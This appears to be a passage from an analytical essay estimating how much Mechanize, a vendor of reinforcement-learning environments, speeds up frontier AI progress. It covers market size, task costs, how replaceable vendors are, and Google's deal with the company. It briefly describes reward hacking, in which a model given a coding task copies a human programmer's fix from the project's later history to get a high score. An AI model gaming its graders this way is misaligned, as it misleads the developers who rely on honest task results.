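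Kulveit objected that the founders treated humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He thought a civilisation that became better at acting deliberately could choose how its technology develops. Ilija Lichkovski argued that a few people at decisive moments shape history far more than everyone else. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Lichkovski thought even an environment sold to a top lab slightly changes how the transition to advanced AI is likely to go. A colleague took up his critique in *human agency at stake*.

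These replies make a good case that societies can steer technology, but a society can do so even when no single firm can. Suppose ten vendors are ready to serve the labs. Each founder can truthfully say that the other nine would carry on, yet a law that stopped all ten would cause a long delay. Petrov mattered because nobody else was in his position at that moment, which isn't true of a vendor with close competitors.

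The founders closed their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago replied that people who truly believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to work for it. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can think an outcome is inevitable and still want it to arrive sooner. The founders appear to think this, since they described the only real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. But then the inevitability of automation doesn't answer critics who object to hastening it. A firm also can't consistently tell recruits that they will speed up automation and tell critics that its effect on the speed is negligible.

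### A rough estimate

A simple formula makes it easier to see what "negligible" would require:

days gained = T × e × s × (1 − r)

Here T is the length of the period in days, e is the share of frontier progress due to environments that labs buy, s is the firm's share of those environments, and r is the fraction of the firm's contribution that others would have replaced.

Suppose that over one year bought environments account for 30 per cent of progress, the firm supplies 2 per cent of them, and others would have replaced 80 per cent of what it supplied. The firm then adds about half a day of progress (365 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2). If environments instead account for half of progress, the firm supplies a tenth of them, and others would have replaced only half of what it supplied, it adds about nine days (365 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5). All of these inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration. The second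 result is about 20 times the first, and the biggest reason is the firm's larger share of the market.

The formula omits several things that could make the effect larger. A new vendor may push rivals to work faster, and its success may draw investors and engineers into the field. In a 2023 forum exchange about Anthropic, one participant guessed that the company's existence had shortened AI timelines by three to five months, mostly by leading OpenAI to release products earlier. Another replied that getting a product some months sooner does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. Better models also help with AI research, so a day gained now may produce further gains later. If each day gained led to another fifth of a day, and so on, the total would rise by a quarter, and in a software singularity it could rise by far more.

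Other omissions point the other way. The formula gives each environment an average share of the credit, but a lab that already has thousands of coding tasks probably gains little from another hundred, while an environment that teaches a skill no other vendor covers could contribute much more than the average. The formula also leaves out Todd's chain of replacements. If Mechanize takes a contract from a rival, the rival's engineers may build something else that speeds up AI. Mechanize's founders might have joined a lab sooner if they hadn't started a company. And as 80,000 Hours points out, slower progress now could mean faster progress later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. Speeding up progress by a day in 2026 may therefore bring the finish forward by less than a day.

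### What half a day is worth

An earlier forum post attempted a similar calculation for a much smaller project, an engineer's tool for automating part of coding. The post assumed that such work hastens dangerous AI, and estimated that a typical 400-hour project would shorten the lives of existing people by about 17 years in total, or roughly 370 hours of life for every hour worked. Shared among 8 billion people, 17 years is only about 0.07 seconds each. The total is alarming because the world's population is large, and a tiny change in when dangerous AI arrives would be enough to produce it.

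One reader objected that only frontier work matters and that most of it happens at the main labs. The reader added that the average project might even slow AI down by keeping engineers busy with something else. The author found this plausible and accepted that, if so, an estimate for the average project might not help much in judging a particular one.

The objection makes a large difference for Mechanize, which sells directly to frontier labs. At the post's rate, a firm of 35 people each working 2,000 hours a year would cause the loss of about 3,000 years of life annually. In the half-day illustration, if advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone when it arrives, 8 billion people losing half a day each would lose about a million years in expectation. That is over 300 times the first figure, probably in large part because the formula credits the firm with frontier work.

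The author later noticed a more basic flaw, which is that hurrying seems good if nobody can change how likely AI is to turn out safe, because the benefits of reaching a good future sooner outweigh the harm of dying sooner in a bad one. Another reader complained that the post counted only harms, which would make almost any activity look terrible.

So the value of half a day depends on what the time would be used for. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths, as Barnett hopes, getting it half a day earlier might save some 80,000 lives. But if another year of safety research would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, half a day of research would cut it by a little over 0.001 points, which for 8 billion people is about 100,000 lives in expectation. On these invented numbers the two effects nearly cancel, so even for half a day the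 balance depends, like Barnett's argument, on whether extra time lowers the risk and how much future generations count.

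## How much vendors contribute to frontier models

Mechanize could speed up a year of AI progress by half a day or nine days, depending on the market it sells to. Its effect is large only if environments drive much of the progress at the frontier, labs buy many of them from outside vendors, and no other vendor could soon supply what Mechanize does.

### Environments and the pace of progress

AI has improved faster since labs began to concentrate on RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem before answering, though OpenAI didn't release the first of these models, o1, until September 2024.

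OpenAI's own models are better evidence. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, not Mechanize's investor Dwarkesh Patel.) If so, 18 months of gains came from what OpenAI did after the initial training. But that work included better training methods and far more computing power as well as better tasks, so we can't tell from this how much the environments contributed.

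Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and smaller AI developers for a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. They concluded that making good tasks had become a key bottleneck, much as Mechanize's founders had predicted. Some of the interviewees sell environments, so they benefit if labs believe this. Epoch also has ties to Mechanize's founders and to the labs.

Counting environments is a poor way to measure what vendors contribute, because an environment's usefulness depends on its quality. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model given a coding task may search the project's later history and copy a human programmer's fix. Vendors have to revise a grader many times to prevent this. Several interviewees also wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of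 the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. A lab researcher complained that many vendors' copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in 2025 that better environments would matter but did not expect them to push progress above its existing trend. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He argued that a steady trend is made up of many hard-won advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that any extra effort labs put into environments is taken from other projects that were probably not much worse. He allowed that the tasks labs had trained on until then might have been so poor that good ones would cause a jump, but he saw little public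 evidence for that.

His argument counts against a surge, but vendors could still contribute a lot. If better environments are among the advances that sustain the trend, progress would slow without them. His point about shifting effort is a stronger reason to think vendors matter less. A lab that couldn't buy good environments would spend the money on its next-best project and lose only the difference in value between the two.

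Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. People often use "algorithmic progress" for anything that gets more capability out of the same computing power, which includes better environments, model designs and training methods. If Kaplan used the term this way, his account doesn't show how much of the progress came from environments.

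### What a bad task costs

RL uses a lot of computing power for each thing a model learns. When a model learns by predicting text, it gets feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word). In RL, it may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a score, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, used this expense to argue that labs should pay more for good tasks. They valued computing power at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for its model Grok 4, because a lab that uses its chips for training gives up that income. They expected a typical rollout to grow from about 100,000 tokens to 500,000 within a year. The cost then builds up as follows:

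- One rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50.
- A training run with 64 rollouts of the task costs 64 × $7.50 = $480.
- Using the task in five runs costs 5 × $480 = $2,400.

Suppose a lab can buy a sound task for $2,000 or a faulty one for $200. The faulty task saves $1,800, but if the model learns nothing from it, the lab wastes $2,400 of computing power. With shorter rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, the waste would be only $480, and the lab would have much less reason to pay for quality.

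Mechanize's founders predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They sell hand-built tasks, so they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated likely spending on the average environment by perhaps a factor of ten or more. Many tasks are smaller than the one in the example, and the true computing cost could easily be a third of what xAI charges, since its price includes a markup. Labs also have an established way to buy more chips, while good environments are hard to produce quickly in large numbers. Greenblatt accepted that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks.

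Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put prices at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare, especially complex software tasks at $20,000. Ordinary tasks therefore cost less than the founders forecast, but there could still be a small market for very expensive ones.

### How much labs buy from outside

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. The contracts Barber and Denain heard about were far smaller, often six or seven figures per quarter. Kourabi and Patel thought Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. If twelve of them each received $5 million a quarter, the total would be $240 million a year. To spend $1 billion, Anthropic would have needed many more vendors or much larger contracts.

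Even $1 billion is small compared with the cost of computing power. Barber and Denain cited a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. But an input's share of spending doesn't show how much it contributes to progress. If Erdil and colleagues are right that poor tasks waste computing power, the quality of relatively cheap tasks could determine how much a lab gets from its computing budget.

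Revenue figures for the wider industry are larger, but most cover much more than environments. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's revenue at over $1.4 billion in 2024 and believed Surge was earning close to $1 billion a year by January 2026. These figures are analysts' estimates and don't come from audited accounts. Both firms, like their competitor Mercor, built their businesses on human-labelled data and expert contractors, so their combined revenue would greatly overstate the market for environments.

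Mechanize's revenue does not appear to be public. The Next Web relayed a report that one of its engineers takes about a week to build a task. If 25 of its roughly 35 staff did nothing else for 50 weeks, they would finish 1,250 tasks a year. At the usual price of $2,000, the tasks would bring in $2.5 million, or $100,000 per engineer, which would hardly cover salaries in San Francisco. Mechanize therefore probably charges much more or sells the same tasks to several labs. It would have to earn about $16,000 per task to supply 2 per cent of a $1 billion market, the lower share assumed in the earlier estimate of days gained. That is possible, but near the top of the reported range.

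Labs also build environments themselves, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been building substantially more in-house. OpenAI, which Kourabi and Patel believed spent more on data than Anthropic, was assembling an in-house team to rely less on outside suppliers. Vendors often can't tell how much their work contributes, because they don't always know what a lab does with an environment after buying it.

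The clearest claim that environments from outside vendors made a big difference is about labs behind the frontier. Kourabi and Patel thought that Surge was selling environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If they are right, vendors can help other labs catch up even when they do little for the labs at the frontier.

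### How easily labs could replace a vendor

More than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic was often a new vendor's first customer, and Kourabi and Patel thought it wanted many suppliers so that environments would become cheap and interchangeable. If Anthropic succeeds, losing one vendor will do it little harm.

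In 2025, Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, one of the industry's largest suppliers. Several other labs then largely stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they needed. Surge and others took over much of the work, and frontier models kept improving. This suggests that labs can replace even a very large vendor within months, at least for the human-labelled data that Scale mainly sold. It is weaker evidence that they could replace a vendor of difficult environments, which depend more on the skill of a few engineers.

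Free and automated alternatives are growing too. Prime Intellect, which runs an open hub for environments, released more than 365,000 open tasks in July 2026. SWE-rebench, an automated system that Kourabi and Patel describe, starts with 450,000 code changes that programmers proposed on the software site GitHub. For each suitable change, a model works out how to install the project, and the system checks that some tests fail before the change and pass after it. About 5 per cent of the changes become tasks, 21,336 in total. SWE-smith, another automated system, plants bugs in working code and keeps those that make a test fail. EnvHarness, from August 2026, is another effort to automate environment building.

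These methods produce far more tasks than Mechanize's engineers could write by hand. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, about 20 times the yearly output estimated above for Mechanize. But most automated tasks involve making a limited change to existing code. In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test in which a model has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch (a program that runs games for Nintendo's old handheld console). Collecting bug fixes can't produce a task like that. Mechanize is easy to replace if labs mainly need more tasks of ordinary difficulty, but harder to replace if they need long projects with graders that a model can't fool.

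Two founders told Barber and Denain that labs pay about four to five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment. The higher price doesn't show that each environment is irreplaceable, because a vendor that sells to only one lab gives up sales to the others. With perhaps five large customers in the market, those lost sales alone could explain the difference.

### What Google's deal reveals

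Google's interest in Mechanize is the best evidence that the company had something hard to find elsewhere. On 5 August 2026, Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that a deal could be worth more than $1.5 billion. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, said Mechanize was valued at $500 million in April. Under the plan, Mechanize would keep ownership of the technology it licensed to Google.

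Business Insider reported on 11 September that the deal was done. According to IT之家, the people who joined Google DeepMind with Besiroglu work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and RL. Mechanize has a new chief executive and is expected to continue its other business. The final price remains undisclosed. IT之家 wrote that the financial terms were now public, but the only figure it gave was the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

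The $1.5 billion under discussion comes to about $43 million for each of Mechanize's 35 employees, including those who would not move. Google has paid both much less and more in similar deals. Reuters reported in *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) that Google paid Contextual AI $80 million to $90 million, and paid $2.4 billion in licence fees for the coding startup Windsurf. The $1.5 billion could have covered licence fees, salaries and payments to investors, so it can't be treated as the price of environments alone.

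Still, Google could have bought from dozens of other vendors, downloaded open tasks or assigned its own engineers to the work. Its willingness to discuss such a sum suggests it thought those options would take too long or produce worse results, which counts against the claim that anyone could do what Mechanize does. It is weaker evidence of how long Google would have needed to catch up without the deal, because getting a competitive coding product even a few months earlier could be worth over a billion dollars to a company of Google's size.

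The price also reflects value to Google, which was behind its competitors. SiliconANGLE reported that people generally considered Google's coding agents inferior to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the following month Google gave more of its engineers access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for their own coding. Kourabi and Patel had already noted that Google used relatively little computing power on the later stages of training. If Mechanize's staff help Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, Google gains a great deal even if the frontier does not advance.

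The deal could slow the leaders slightly. Mechanize had been selling to several labs, and engineers who join Google no longer build environments for the others. Anthropic and OpenAI may also grow wary of buying from a company so close to a competitor, as labs did with Scale AI. But a stronger Google could push them to release models sooner and spend more on the next ones. eWeek raised this possibility in its headline, *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*. For anyone worried about a race, this pressure on rivals may matter more than any improvement Mechanize brings to Google's own models.

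### From better coding to faster AI research

Vendors could also affect the frontier through AI research. When an environment makes a model better at programming, the model helps a lab's researchers set up experiments, fix failed training runs and build the next model. This help can speed up research even without a software singularity, which Barnett thought unlikely.

In November 2026, the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic shared. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

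The finding does not contradict Greenblatt's argument. Greenblatt doubted that better environments would by themselves push progress above the trend, while METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. But environments probably contributed indirectly, because Anthropic trains its models on them and those models then help with the research. Coding environments are central to what Anthropic buys, and Kourabi and Patel described the company as an aggressive customer.

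METR's assessment does not measure the vendors' contribution separately. Anthropic's models also learned to program from their initial training and from environments that its own staff built, and they improved through better training methods. Even if outside vendors supplied a tenth of the useful coding tasks, removing those tasks might reduce the speed-up by much less than a tenth, because Anthropic could train longer on the rest. To measure the effect of the vendors' tasks, a lab would have to train the same model with and without them, then compare how much each version helped its researchers.
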